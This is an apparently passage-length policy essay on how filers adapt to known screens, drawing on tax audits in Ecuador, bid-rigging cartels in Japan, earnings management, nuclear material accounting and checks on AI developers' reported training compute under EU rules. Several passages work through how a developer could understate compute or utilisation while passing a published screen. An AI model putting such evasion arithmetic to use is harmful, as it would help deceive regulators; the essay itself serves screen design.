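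Some of the new costs may still have been real. Across all companies in Ecuador, 26% of returns reported *lower* costs than other records showed. Tax staff chose whom to audit partly by profit as a share of revenue, so a company that hid sales had a reason to hide purchases too.

Suppose a company with $1 million in revenue and $900,000 in costs reports only $300,000 in revenue and $280,000 in costs. Its reported taxable profit is $20,000 instead of $100,000. If the authority then finds the missing revenue, the company must report $980,000 in costs to keep its taxable profit at $20,000. Of the $700,000 in added costs, $620,000 are real and $80,000 are invented, but the corrected return doesn't distinguish them. Carrillo and colleagues therefore conclude only that at least some of the new costs were probably fake.

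The companies were responding to a flag on an old return, which they had filled in without knowing the rule. However, the researchers also found what they call suggestive evidence that companies reported both higher revenue and higher costs on later returns. They cite a similar shift in the Philippines, where importers switched to another way of avoiding customs duty after officials cracked down on the one they had been using.

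### Choosing words for a machine

A filer can describe bad news in words that a screen does not count. Many investors use programs that score company reports by counting negative words. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it became a leading standard for such programs. Earlier programs had often relied on a general list from Harvard.

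Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, examined whether companies changed their wording after the new list appeared. They used past bulk downloads to estimate how many computers were likely to read each company's filings, then compared the top third of companies with the bottom third. Up to 2010, the difference between scores on the new list and the Harvard list had followed the same trend in both groups. Afterwards, the top third used fewer words from the new list relative to the bottom third, but did not cut back in the same way on words from the Harvard list. If their businesses had simply been doing better, negative words from both lists should have become rarer.

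A second test gave a similar result. In 2018, Google introduced BERT, a language model that investors can use to judge the tone of whole passages. Afterward, negative tone as measured by BERT fell more at companies whose shareholders had the skills to use such tools. The researchers also found that companies adjusted their language more if they would soon need to raise money, and less if they faced a high risk of lawsuits.

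A company can choose milder words without lying. It could write "the plant failed, causing a loss of $40 million" or "we closed the plant at a cost of $40 million", and both could be true, but a program that counted "failed" and "loss" would score the second version as less negative. AI developers might also choose milder words if a regulator counted words in their risk summaries, although the companies in this study were trying to please investors and raise their share price.

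### Staying just inside the cut-off

A variance screen flags tenders in which the bids are too close together. A cartel that knows this can tell the losing firms to bid well above the chosen winner. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022), in *Screening Adaptive Cartels*, looked for signs of this in about 400 auctions that the Japanese city of Tsuchiura held between 2007 and 2009. For each bid, they calculated

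Δ = (own bid − lowest rival bid) / reserve price

where the reserve price is the most that the city will pay. Suppose the reserve price is 100 million yen and three firms bid 95, 97 and 98 million. The winner has a Δ of −2%, and the other two have +2% and +3%. If firms compete, some should win or lose very narrowly, so there should be plenty of values near zero. In Tsuchiura there were hardly any. Few winning bids were close to the reserve price either, although a cartel would normally want to charge as much as it could.

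A shortage of close bids is suspicious because the winners could have charged more. In the example, the winner could have bid 96 million yen, still won, and earned another million. A competitive firm does not know its rivals' bids in advance, but if close bids are rare, it should learn from experience that it can safely ask for more.

This reasoning leads to another screen, in which an analyst counts how many auctions a firm would still have won if all its bids had been slightly higher. A competitive firm that raised every bid by 1% should lose at least about 1% of its wins. The analyst flags a firm that would have lost clearly less than that. A cartel that keeps its bids apart to pass the variance screen can therefore fail this one. Ortner and colleagues call it a *safe test*, meaning that truthful filers pass it with a probability approaching one as data accumulate.

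*Data Driven Regulation* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2018) found the same shortage of close bids in a much larger set of auctions, about 90,000 that a Japanese ministry held for construction work between 2001 and 2006. The shortage almost disappeared among bids below 80% of the reserve price. Rounding is an unlikely cause, because firms presumably round low bids as well as high ones.

Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms in these auctions. In three of them, close bids returned after the investigation began. The exception was a group of concrete suppliers, who at first denied the accusations and, according to court documents, kept colluding for some time. The shortage of close bids seems to be a sign of collusion, and the firms in the other three groups may have started competing when it ended. But those firms were reacting to an investigation, which is more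 alarming than a published statistic, and a careful cartel could also have learned to imitate competitive bids.

It is less clear that the cartels kept their bids apart because of a screen. Ortner and colleagues call their evidence of adaptation suggestive and mention another possible explanation, that a go-between helps the cartel coordinate its bids. The losing firms in See-Gaster also left a gap of 2–3%, perhaps only to make sure that the cartel's chosen firm won. Ortner and colleagues name Brazil, South Korea, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as examples of countries whose competition authorities screen for collusion, but not Japan. A gap that opened soon after an authority announced a variance screen would be much stronger evidence.

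### Changing real conduct to avoid the duty

Companies that plan a merger above a certain size must usually notify a competition authority, which can then examine it. This threshold works like a very simple screen that everyone knows. Ortner and colleagues cite two studies, by Wollmann (2019) and Cunningham and colleagues (2021), that found that mergers and acquisitions bunched below the sizes at which they would face more scrutiny.

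As with any bunching, some of these deals may be honestly priced. Suppose companies must report any deal worth at least $100 million, and a buyer is willing to pay $104 million for a business. The seller could keep a $6 million warehouse and sell the rest for $98 million. The companies would have changed the deal itself, and the price would be accurate. Or the buyer could pay $98 million for the whole business and another $6 million to its founder for consulting work that nobody expects him to do, which would make the stated price misleading. Both deals would appear at $98 million in a histogram, so an investigator would need the contracts and records of later payments to tell them apart.

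A lawful change can still defeat the purpose of a rule. If the two companies were each other's main competitors, selling the business without its warehouse could harm customers as much as selling it with the warehouse. The authority would have no false report to punish, though it might want to lower the threshold.

Third parties' records can help distinguish a company that has shrunk from one that only looks smaller on paper. If a company in Ecuador had cut its purchases, its suppliers would have declared fewer sales to it. When a company reported costs below its suppliers' figures, it had probably made the purchases and left them out.

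### The return of small losses

For many years, American companies reported surprisingly few small losses and surprisingly many small profits. Researchers call this the *zero-earnings discontinuity*, and since the late 1990s many have taken it as evidence that managers turn small losses into small profits. In *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015) found that the discontinuity vanished soon after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The act imposed stricter rules on auditors and companies' internal controls, so managers may have become more honest.

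Companies may also have become better at hiding manipulation. A manager who knew that a tiny profit looked suspicious could aim for a larger one. This would reduce the excess of small profits but not the shortage of small losses. Other companies could reduce that shortage by making large losses look small. If a company lost $50 million and reported a loss of $2 million, the distribution would look more natural even though the accounts were less accurate. Makarem, Hussainey and Zalata (2018), in *Earnings management in the aftermath of the zero-earnings discontinuity disappearance*, likewise argue that manipulation could have contributed to the discontinuity's disappearance.

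Part of the change came from new kinds of companies listing their shares, not from managers' behaviour. In *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022) point to the many companies with almost no sales that joined the stock market during the internet boom. Researchers often measure earnings as a share of a company's market value. If a new company is worth $1 billion and loses $4 million, its result is −0.4%, which counts as a small loss. Such companies would have helped fill the gap just below zero even if no one had stopped manipulating earnings.

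Chardonnens and colleagues removed companies with sales below $2 million and compared the number of small losses with the number expected from a smooth distribution. The shortfall fell from 41% in 2002 to 9% in 2004, but was back at 41% in 2010. From 1987 to 2019, they saw a gradual decline in the shortfall and no sharp drop caused by the act. Managers may also have had less reason to avoid a loss. Before 1995, positive income was an important condition for staying listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and the exchange later relaxed this rule.

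A change in real conduct could also have contributed. *Evidence that financing decisions contribute to the zero-earnings discontinuity* reports a discontinuity in earnings before tax but none in earnings before interest, so companies' interest payments seem to have helped create it. A company that borrows less pays less interest, so its profit really is higher.

Quarterly accounts are a useful comparison because, unlike annual accounts, they do not need an audit. According to *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025), the discontinuity in quarterly earnings persisted after 2002 and shrank less than the one in annual earnings. The same companies file both, so a change in the kinds of companies listed cannot easily explain the difference. Stricter audits probably prevented some manipulation of annual earnings, but some managers may have continued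 it in the quarterly figures, much as the companies in Ecuador used costs that were hard to check.

Even in annual accounts, companies continued to beat analysts' forecasts by small margins suspiciously often, perhaps because managers who no longer worried about a small loss still worried about disappointing analysts.

### Data that would tell the responses apart

The screened figure alone can rarely show how a filer has responded, but the rest of the filing and an independent measurement can help.

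| Response | Screened figure | Rest of the filing | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the truth | Moves to its true value | Accurate | Agrees with the filing |
| Moving the falsehood | Passes the screen, and may be true | Offsetting changes, often in items that are hard to verify | Contradicts the changed items |
| Staying just inside | Bunches near the cut-off | May not change | Contradicts the screened figure |
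| Changing real conduct | May bunch near the cut-off | Changes to match the new conduct | Agrees with the filing, but differs from earlier measurements |

These comparisons still would not prove that the screen caused the change, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act came at about the same time as many other events. A regulator could test for the effect by announcing a screen to only some filers. For example, it could tell 500 of 1,000 filers, chosen at random, and then audit 200 from each group after the next round of reports. It would choose the audited filers at random too, so that the audits include filers the screen did not flag.

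Suppose the screen flags 10% of the uninformed filers and 4% of the informed ones. If the auditors find false statements in 12% of the filings in both groups, the informed filers have only learned to avoid flags. If the auditors find them in 12% of the uninformed group's filings and 5% of the informed group's, the announcement probably made filers more honest. That difference is about 2.5 standard errors. With only 20 audits in each group, it would be 0.8, and the regulator could not distinguish it from chance.

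The trial would be less informative if filers who knew about the screen told the others, which is likely in a small industry. Auditors would also have to check every item in each filing. If Ecuador's tax authority had audited only revenue, many of the companies that reported doubtful new costs would have looked honest.

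## Can a known screen still deter misreporting?

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the company expects to lose at least as much from lying as it gains. Suppose a false report brings a gain of G, which the filer keeps whatever happens later. If the authority detects the falsehood and imposes a fine of P with probability q, lying doesn't pay when

q × P ≥ G

In a hypothetical European case, a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would earn an extra €50 million by understating its training compute and launching a model sooner. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million, so a detection probability of 50/600, or 8.3%, is enough to deter the false report. If the developer expects a fine of only €60 million, the probability must be 83%.

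A single $1 million penalty, like California's, cannot deter a lie worth more than $1 million, however likely the developer is to pay it. A developer that gains $10 million still comes out $9 million ahead after paying. If it repeated the falsehood in eight quarterly summaries and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum penalty would rise to $8 million, still less than the gain. Loss of reputation could matter more. If the court case also drove away customers worth $92 million, the total loss would be $100 million, and a 10% probability of that loss would be enough to deter the lie.

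The probability q is lower than the screen's detection rate, because a flag only starts an inspection. If a screen flags 70% of false filings, inspectors prove half of those filings false, and the authority fines four-fifths of the filers it has proof against, q is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 28%. That would be more than enough to deter misreporting in the European case. But the 70% is an average over all false filings, and a filer that knows the cut-off can choose a false figure that the screen won't flag. Unless the authority has another way to detect the false figure, q is close to zero for that filer, and even a €600 million fine won't deter it.

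### Lying up to the cut-off

Knowing the cut-off does not let a filer report whatever it likes. The ten invented developers that reported their utilisation had a median of 39.5% and a median absolute deviation of 2.5 points. A screen that flags modified z-scores beyond 3.5 passes any report within

3.5 × 2.5 / 0.6745 ≈ 13

points of the median. The developer that reported 5% could have reported 27% without getting a flag. Suppose its true utilisation was 43%, and it calculates its training compute from its chip-hours, the chips' peak performance and its utilisation. The false 27% would then cut its reported compute by 37%. The published screen limits the size of the lie, but a developer that is only 8% above a threshold doesn't need a bigger one.

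To use the full 13 points, the developer has to predict its peers' reports. If their figures are closer together, with a median absolute deviation of 1.5, the margin shrinks to about 8 points and the screen flags the 27% figure. A developer that is unsure of its peers' figures would report one nearer the middle, so this uncertainty deters some of the misreporting that a secret cut-off would. It offers little protection if last year's reports are public or the companies talk to one another.

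### Falsification at a price

A lie can take work and carry risk even if no screen flags it. Staff have to produce logs that agree with the false figure, and everyone who knows about it could tell the regulator. If the work and risk grow faster than the size of the lie, a filer will misstate its figure until going one point further would add as much work and risk as benefit.

Suppose each point of shading is worth €1 million, and shading by s points costs €50,000 × s². The cost of going slightly further is then €100,000 × s per point, which reaches €1 million at 10 points. In general, if a point is worth g and the total cost is cs²/2, the filer shades by

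s = g / c

If all developers had the same g and c, they would all underreport by 10 points. A regulator that knew this could recover the true figures by adding 10 points to every report, even though every report would be false.

This correction fails when developers gain different amounts from underreporting. Suppose one developer has a true utilisation of 45%, gains €1.5 million for each point it underreports, and underreports by 15 points. Another has a true utilisation of 35%, gains €0.5 million per point, and underreports by 5. Both report 30%, so the regulator cannot tell them apart.

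*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a general version of this problem. In its model, each person has a natural action, which they would take if nobody were judging them, and a gaming ability, which is how easily they can improve on that action. As the stakes rise, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. In the example above, differences in costs and differences in gains have the same effect, because only the ratio of g to c matters.

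The loss of information can be large. Suppose the developers' true figures have a standard deviation of 3 points, and the amounts by which they shade their reports have a standard deviation of 1 point and are unrelated to the true figures. True differences then account for 9/(9 + 1), or 90%, of the variance in the reports. If all the gains triple, the standard deviation of the shading rises to 3 points and the share falls to 50%. Tripling every developer's cost of falsifying would bring the share back to 90%.

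Frankel and Kartik also find that showing people's actions to new observers can make those actions less informative to existing observers. For instance, a compute figure that only a regulator reads might be fairly reliable, but become less so once investors start to judge companies by it.

### Choosing a rule that allows for gaming

Filers will respond to a published rule, so the regulator could try to choose one that works well after they do. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people based on their data. The Contestant sees the rule and can change the data, at a cost, before submitting them. Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a Contestant facing rejection will make a change that secures acceptance only if it costs less than 2. The Jury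 wants its decisions to be right for the *original* data.

Hardt and colleagues use the example of school admissions. Pupils tend to do better if their parents own many books, but a school that selected pupils on this basis would encourage parents to buy books that nobody reads. Suppose pupils from homes with more than 100 books deserve a place, a book costs €10, and parents value a place at €500. Parents will then buy up to 50 books to get a place. If the school sets its cut-off at 100, it will admit pupils from homes that started with just over 50. If it sets the cut-off at 150, only families that started with more than 100 books will find it worth reaching, and every decision will be correct, but many deserving families will have to buy books they don't want.

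An algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule if the cost of changing the data has a simple form, which Hardt and colleagues call *separable*:

cost = max{0, c₂(new data) − c₁(original data)}

The book example fits this form because the cost is the price of the new collection minus the price of the old one. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal rule is hard. A regulator that screens a single number could try every cut-off, so these results matter mainly for complicated screens.

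The regulator will find it harder to learn what falsification costs. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, with assumed costs for changing each feature of a message. It beat a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were very inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. But they could reason about what a spammer loses by removing a harmful link, whereas a regulator would have to guess what it costs a developer to alter its training logs.

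Moving the cut-off also works only if deserving people game the rule too. Suppose a regulator expects developers to shade their utilisation figures by 8 points, so it flags figures more than 5 points from the median instead of 13. An honest developer whose true figure is 10 points below the median must then falsify its report or accept a flag. The approach is better suited to lawful choices, and Hardt and colleagues define gaming as conduct that isn't dishonest or against the rules. If a developer can lower its compute estimate by up to 20% by choosing among permitted methods, the regulator could ask about every estimate above 80% of the threshold. An honest developer in that range would only have to answer some questions.

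### A test that strengthens a cartel

A badly chosen screen can do worse than miss false reports. Ortner and colleagues, whose work on Japanese auctions appeared earlier, give an example in which a screen helps a cartel survive. The screen, a *structural-break test*, flags firms if the winning price jumps from one level to another. The test seems sensible because such a jump can mean that a cartel has formed or collapsed.

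An invented example shows how it backfires. Two firms bid repeatedly for contracts on which the buyer will pay up to 100 million yen, and the work costs them nothing. They value income from the next contract at 40% of the same income today. If both always bid 100 million, each wins half the contracts, and its expected earnings are worth 50 + 20 + 8 + …, or about 83 million yen today. A firm that bids slightly less wins nearly 100 million at once but earns nothing afterwards, because its partner retaliates by bidding zero from then on. Since 100 is more than 83, each firm would undercut the other, and the cartel cannot last.

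Now suppose a regulator announces that it will examine the first three contracts and fine each firm 200 million yen if the price has jumped up or down by more than 20 million. The firms agree to bid 100, 100 and 80 million, and to compete afterwards. Each expects to earn 50 + 20 + 6.4, or 76.4 million yen in today's terms. A firm that underbids on the first contract still wins nearly 100 million, but the retaliation makes the price collapse and triggers the fine. Because the fine comes two contracts later, it is worth 0.16 × 200, or 32 million yen today, so underbidding earns only about 68 million.

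The last bid of 80 million is the lowest the firms can bid without being flagged. If either underbids it even slightly, the fall exceeds 20 million and both pay. The regulator has thus given the firms a punishment they lacked, one severe enough to keep either from breaking their agreement.

A comparison with peers could have a similar effect on AI filings. Suppose nine of the ten developers report only 60% of their true utilisation, so that their reports run from 21% to 26.4%, while the tenth truthfully reports 40%. The tenth developer's modified z-score is about 7, twice the cut-off, and the screen flags no other developer. A developer that wanted to start reporting truthfully would therefore have to expect an investigation. How much this discourages honesty depends on how heavily an investigation burdens an innocent company. If inspectors quietly ask for the logs and accept true ones, the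 burden should be small.

### Safe tests

A safe test, which truthful filers almost always pass once there are enough data, avoids this problem, but proving that takes a more exact definition. For each firm that competes honestly, the probability of a flag must satisfy

probability of a flag ≤ G(M)

where M is the number of observations and G(M) falls towards zero as M grows. This has to be true in every economic situation that the regulator considers possible, and *whatever the other firms do*.

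The structural-break test is not safe, because an honest firm's prices will also jump if it bids against a cartel during a price war. A test for firms that take turns winning is not safe either. A cartel can time its low bids so that an outsider wins less often just after winning a lot of work, which makes the outsider look like part of the rotation.

One safe test flags a firm if the best rival bid is too often level with its own or just below it. Suppose preparing a bid costs 3 million yen. A competitive firm would bid only if it expected to earn at least 3 million from winning, so lowering its bid by 0.3 million would reduce its profit on each contract it won by at most a tenth. If the best rival bid were level with the firm's own or less than 0.3 million below it more than a tenth of the time, the firm would gain by bidding lower, and a competitive firm would already have done so.

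The regulator allows for chance by flagging a firm only if the share of such near misses exceeds, say, 30%. With these figures, the bound that Ortner and colleagues derive is

G(M) = e^(−0.02M)

The false alarm rate is then at most 13.5% after 100 auctions and 0.03% after 400.

Their proof that safe tests do not strengthen cartels depends on what happens to a firm that leaves. A cartel lasts only while each member expects to do better inside it than outside. The structural-break test makes leaving more expensive by penalizing the firm that leaves. Under a safe test, a firm that leaves and then competes honestly will pay the penalty with a probability of at most G(M). At 0.03%, a penalty of 200 million yen costs such a firm about 67,000 yen on average, too little to keep it in a cartel if it could gain millions by leaving. The cartel therefore can't use the regulator to threaten its own members,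 and an agreement that survives the test would have survived about as well without it.

The argument works only if the firm can leave before the period under examination begins and the false alarm rate falls faster than the penalty rises. If a regulator collected ten times as much data but imposed a penalty a million times larger, honest firms might have as much to fear as before.

Ortner and colleagues also show that a safe test can break up a cartel, even if the cartel knows the test. In their example, two colluding firms would earn most if both always bid the highest price the buyer accepts. But that makes every auction a tie, so the firms would fail the test for near misses. To pass, they have to keep some of their bids apart, so the winner must sometimes charge less. This reduces the profit that holds the cartel together. Firms that were only just patient enough to collude will then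 undercut each other.

More patient firms may be able to adapt and keep colluding, and Ortner and colleagues predict that any cartel that persists will almost always pass the screen.

### Safety in AI filings

Honest bidding in an auction follows a pattern because a competitive firm won't pass up an easy profit, but truthful filings have no comparable pattern because a developer's true utilisation could be almost anything. A safe test for filings would need a relationship that holds whenever a filer tells the truth, whatever its competitors report.

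A bank's value-at-risk figure is a loss threshold that, if accurate, its daily losses exceed on about 1% of trading days, whatever other banks report. Suppose a regulator flags any bank whose losses exceed its figure on more than 2% of days. If the days are independent, a bank with an accurate figure has about a 4% chance of being flagged after 250 days and less than a 0.2% chance after 1,000. For a bank whose losses exceed its figure at a long-run rate of 3% of days, the chance of being flagged rises from 76% after 250 days to 97% after 1,000.

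AI developers file much less often. A developer that submits a risk summary every three months would need 25 years to produce 100 of them, and it would have replaced its models many times by then. The relationship between true figures may also change. The regulator has to consider every situation an honest filer might face, and for AI this includes chips and training methods that don't exist yet. If a new method halves the energy used in training, a test based on last year's ratio of energy to compute would flag the honest company that adopted it first.

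The penalty is also more limited for AI developers than in the model, where the regulator can make the expected penalty from an investigation as large as it likes. The law caps the fine, and a developer whose reported numbers don't fit the expected relationship may still have a lawful explanation.

### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have long used a statistical test on operators who know how it works. They check that plants do not divert material such as plutonium from civilian use to weapons. After each stocktaking, they calculate the *material unaccounted for*:

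opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If nobody had diverted anything and every measurement were exact, the result would be zero. Real measurements contain errors, so the inspectors raise an alarm only when the missing amount exceeds a cut-off. Avenhaus and Canty model such inspections as a game against an operator who knows the test and plans around it.

In a hypothetical plant, the measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 kg, and a cut-off of 3.3 kg gives a false alarm rate of 5%. An operator that removes 8 kg in one period has a 99% chance of causing an alarm. If it removes 2 kg, the chance is still 26%, even though 2 kg is well below the cut-off, because errors may add to the apparent loss. The operator cannot control these errors, so it risks an alarm whenever it removes anything, whereas a developer that reports 27% knows what number the regulator will see.

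An operator could spread a diversion over a year by removing 2 kg in each of four periods. If the inspectors test each period separately, and set the cut-offs so that an honest operator has a 5% chance of any alarm in the whole year, they have a 37% chance of detecting the diversion. If they add up the four results and test the total, the chance rises to 64% with the same false alarm rate. These figures treat the errors in different periods as independent. In fact, an error in one period's closing stock reappears with the opposite sign in the next period's opening stock, so part of the error cancels out in the total and the combined test does better than 64%. However, the inspectors have to wait until the end of the year for the result.

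The operator could also falsify the records so that no material appears to be missing. Inspectors therefore measure some of the material themselves, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits. The test works because physical stocks must balance and someone other than the operator can weigh them. But arithmetic operations leave no physical stock to check, and the EU's documentation form relies on the developer's own measurements.

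### Simulated companies that know the rules

Three models from 2026 describe how companies might respond to rules and audits they know in advance. Their results come from simulations and invented examples, so they can show that a response is possible but not how common it is.

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms over 240 periods. Each firm chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The firms learned from their own results and copied profitable rivals. The paper compared a vague rule with a precise one that a computer could apply. The share of firms operating just inside the legal limit was 36.7% under the vague rule and 41.1% under the precise one. The share that the regulator measured as just inside rose much more, from 28.1% to 40.3%, because its measurements were also more accurate under the precise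 rule. A regulator that saw only the measurements would have greatly overestimated the change in behaviour.

The increase depends on He's assumptions that firms in the simulation also adjust faster and imitate one another more readily under the precise rule. When He improved only the accuracy of the measurements, 37.6% of firms were just inside the limit, hardly more than under the vague rule.

Updating the precise rule from time to time made almost no difference to the clustering. Varying the audits at random and also triggering a review when there were signs of harm to consumers worked better, reducing the share just inside the limit to 38.0% and the simulated harm by about 12% without increasing the expected number of audits. Most of the reduction in harm came from the reviews. When He removed them, harm returned almost to its earlier level, whereas removing the random variation had little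 effect.

In a second model, the companies don't learn. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) tests fixed ways of misreporting against fixed audit policies over 12 rounds. If a company always overstates its result by 5 percentage points, the auditor detects it at the first audit. But a company that knows which four rounds the auditor will check can lie in the other eight without being flagged. When the auditor chose the rounds at random and kept them secret, it detected both of the paper's simple strategies in every run.

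A company can also escape by supplying weaker evidence. The auditor in this model allows for sampling error with a margin of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the reported share and n is the number of cases behind it. If p is 50%, the margin is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. The 5-point overstatement gets a flag in the larger sample but not in the smaller one, so the company can lie safely by reporting on fewer cases. A rule that flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases closes this gap, although it also flags companies that honestly have fewer.

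The third model is about a developer's safety work rather than its reports. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response*, consider an auditor that receives statistics with noise added to protect the people in the data. The auditor can see some harms more clearly than others, and the developer knows which ones. Their example has three kinds of harm, each with an initial size of 1. If the auditor divides its attention equally, the developer reduces each harm to about 0.84. If the auditor concentrates on the first, the developer reduces that one to 0.69 but the other two only to 0.95.

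Total harm rises slightly, from 2.51 to 2.59. Burnat and Davidson still count the change as an improvement because they give the first harm three times as much weight as each of the others. An auditor that cared equally about all three harms would have made things worse by announcing its priorities. The developer in this model never files a false figure, so a screen for false reports would have nothing to flag.

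## Can reported training compute be screened?

A safe test needs a relationship that holds for every truthful filing, and training compute comes closer to having one than most items that AI developers report. A developer can calculate it from two separate sets of records, and the answers should roughly agree. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes both methods. The first starts from the hardware:

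C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieved. For instance, 1,000 chips with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 40% utilisation, perform about 1.03 × 10^24 FLOP.

The second method starts from the model:

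C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training compute is roughly 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) explain the 6 in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The formula ignores some of the work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

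### Implied utilisation

Setting the two formulas equal gives the utilisation that a filing implies:

U = 6PD / (N · L · H)

No chip can run faster than its peak, so a filing that implies utilisation above 100% must be inaccurate, whatever other developers report. No similar limit rules out low values. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% as the usual range for language models, but chips can spend much of their time waiting for data or standing idle after a failure, so a value of 10% justifies only a request for the logs.

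The Chinese developer DeepSeek (2024) published enough figures about its model DeepSeek-V3 to work through an example. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. In pre-training, the first and longest phase, it processed 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. The two sides of the calculation are

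6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing the arithmetic the model needed by the most the chips could have done gives an implied utilisation of about 35%.

An official could easily overestimate the compute from the same figures by using the wrong parameter count. The guidelines define P as the *total* number of parameters because they offer the formula for models that use all their parameters on every token. Using DeepSeek-V3's total of 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active on each token gives an estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the EU threshold, and implies an impossible utilisation of 628%. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters.

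The peak speed is also open to dispute. The 989 trillion figure is the peak for 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of its training, and a chip can perform about twice as many operations per second on those. Using the 8-bit peak lowers the implied utilisation from 35% to 17%, just outside the usual range. Since the run mixed the two formats, a fair figure lies between these values.

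Chip-hours alone can sometimes show whether a model crossed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. At the 16-bit peak rate, DeepSeek's chips could not have reached it in pre-training even at 100% utilisation. At the 8-bit peak rate, they could have performed up to 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so a reviewer would also need to check the token count or the logs.

### Figures that agree because someone made them agree

DeepSeek also reports that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours. Multiplying this by 14.8 gives exactly 2.664 million, so the company probably calculated one of these figures from the others. That is normal in a technical report, but it means the figures' agreement is no evidence that the hours are right.

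A dishonest developer can start from the compute total it wants to report and choose inputs that imply a normal utilisation. Suppose a company uses 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, in 13.3 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If it halves both the tokens and the chip-hours on its form, the reported compute falls to 9.5 × 10^24 and the implied utilisation is still 40%. If it halves only the tokens, the implied utilisation is 20%, still within the usual range. The screen flags the company only if it is careless, for example if it cuts the chip-hours to a third without changing the tokens, which implies a utilisation of 120%.

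Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than ten times between the two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. They choose a wide margin partly because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. They concede that a regulator cannot detect fraud just by comparing figures from the same developer. A tenfold cut-off would catch large errors, but it would miss a developer just above 10^25 FLOP that hides a few per cent of its compute to report a figure below that threshold.

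### A tenfold gap in an apparently honest model

Even the tenfold cut-off can produce a false alarm, and the Commission's annex contains a likely case. Besides the 10^25 threshold, the guidelines set a lower one of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language normally counts as a general-purpose model. To justify this lower threshold, the Commission estimates the training compute of eight unnamed models in the annex. Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters that was trained for 370,000 chip-hours on 80 GB H100s. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates its training compute at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

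The public model card for Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B* lists 1.23 billion parameters and 370,000 hours on the same chip. The annex doesn't confirm the identity, but a coincidence seems very unlikely. The card also supplies a number that the annex leaves out, which is that pre-training used up to 9 trillion tokens. The second formula then gives

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This estimate implies a utilisation of 5%. The Commission's estimate is 9.9 times this one, just inside the tenfold limit. If Meta had used 8 trillion tokens, which "up to 9" allows, the ratio would be 11, and the model would count as evidence of non-compliance.

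The gap could have several innocent explanations. The 50% utilisation was the Commission's assumption, not Meta's figure. The token count covers only pre-training, and Meta then fine-tuned the model in several rounds. The company also made the model by *pruning*, or removing parts of a larger network, and any hours spent on the larger network needed more compute than 1.23 billion parameters would suggest. Finally, it used *distillation*, training the small model to imitate the outputs of larger ones with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Running those larger models probably explains little of the gap, because the card lists that work in a separate column, which totals 86,000 hours.

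A second model on the card, Llama 3.2 3B, helps narrow this down. It has 3.21 billion parameters and the same token limit, but it took only 460,000 chip-hours. The additional parameters required about 1.07 × 10^23 more FLOP and 90,000 more chip-hours, which implies a utilisation of 33%. So the basic training may have run at normal efficiency, with roughly 300,000 hours per model going to work that doesn't grow with the model's size. Two models are too few to establish this, since a straight line fits any two points, but an official could ask the developer what those 300,000 hours were used for.

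The card is also slightly inconsistent, since its table adds up to 919,000 chip-hours for training and running the larger models, while its text gives 916,000. Nobody gains anything from a difference of 0.3%, and a screen that flagged every arithmetical mismatch would waste a lot of time.

The tenfold gap does matter for the lower threshold, because the hardware estimate puts the model well above 10^23 FLOP and the parameter estimate puts it below. A provider of such a model could choose which side of the threshold to report by choosing its estimation method.

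### What the total leaves out

Two honest developers can also report different totals because they count different work. The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, but there are exceptions. A provider need not count compute used for evaluations, for experiments that only added to its staff's knowledge, for generating publicly accessible synthetic data, or for auxiliary models such as those that score answers during fine-tuning. It can also leave out the compute used to train a *parent model*, the larger model that a smaller one imitates in distillation.

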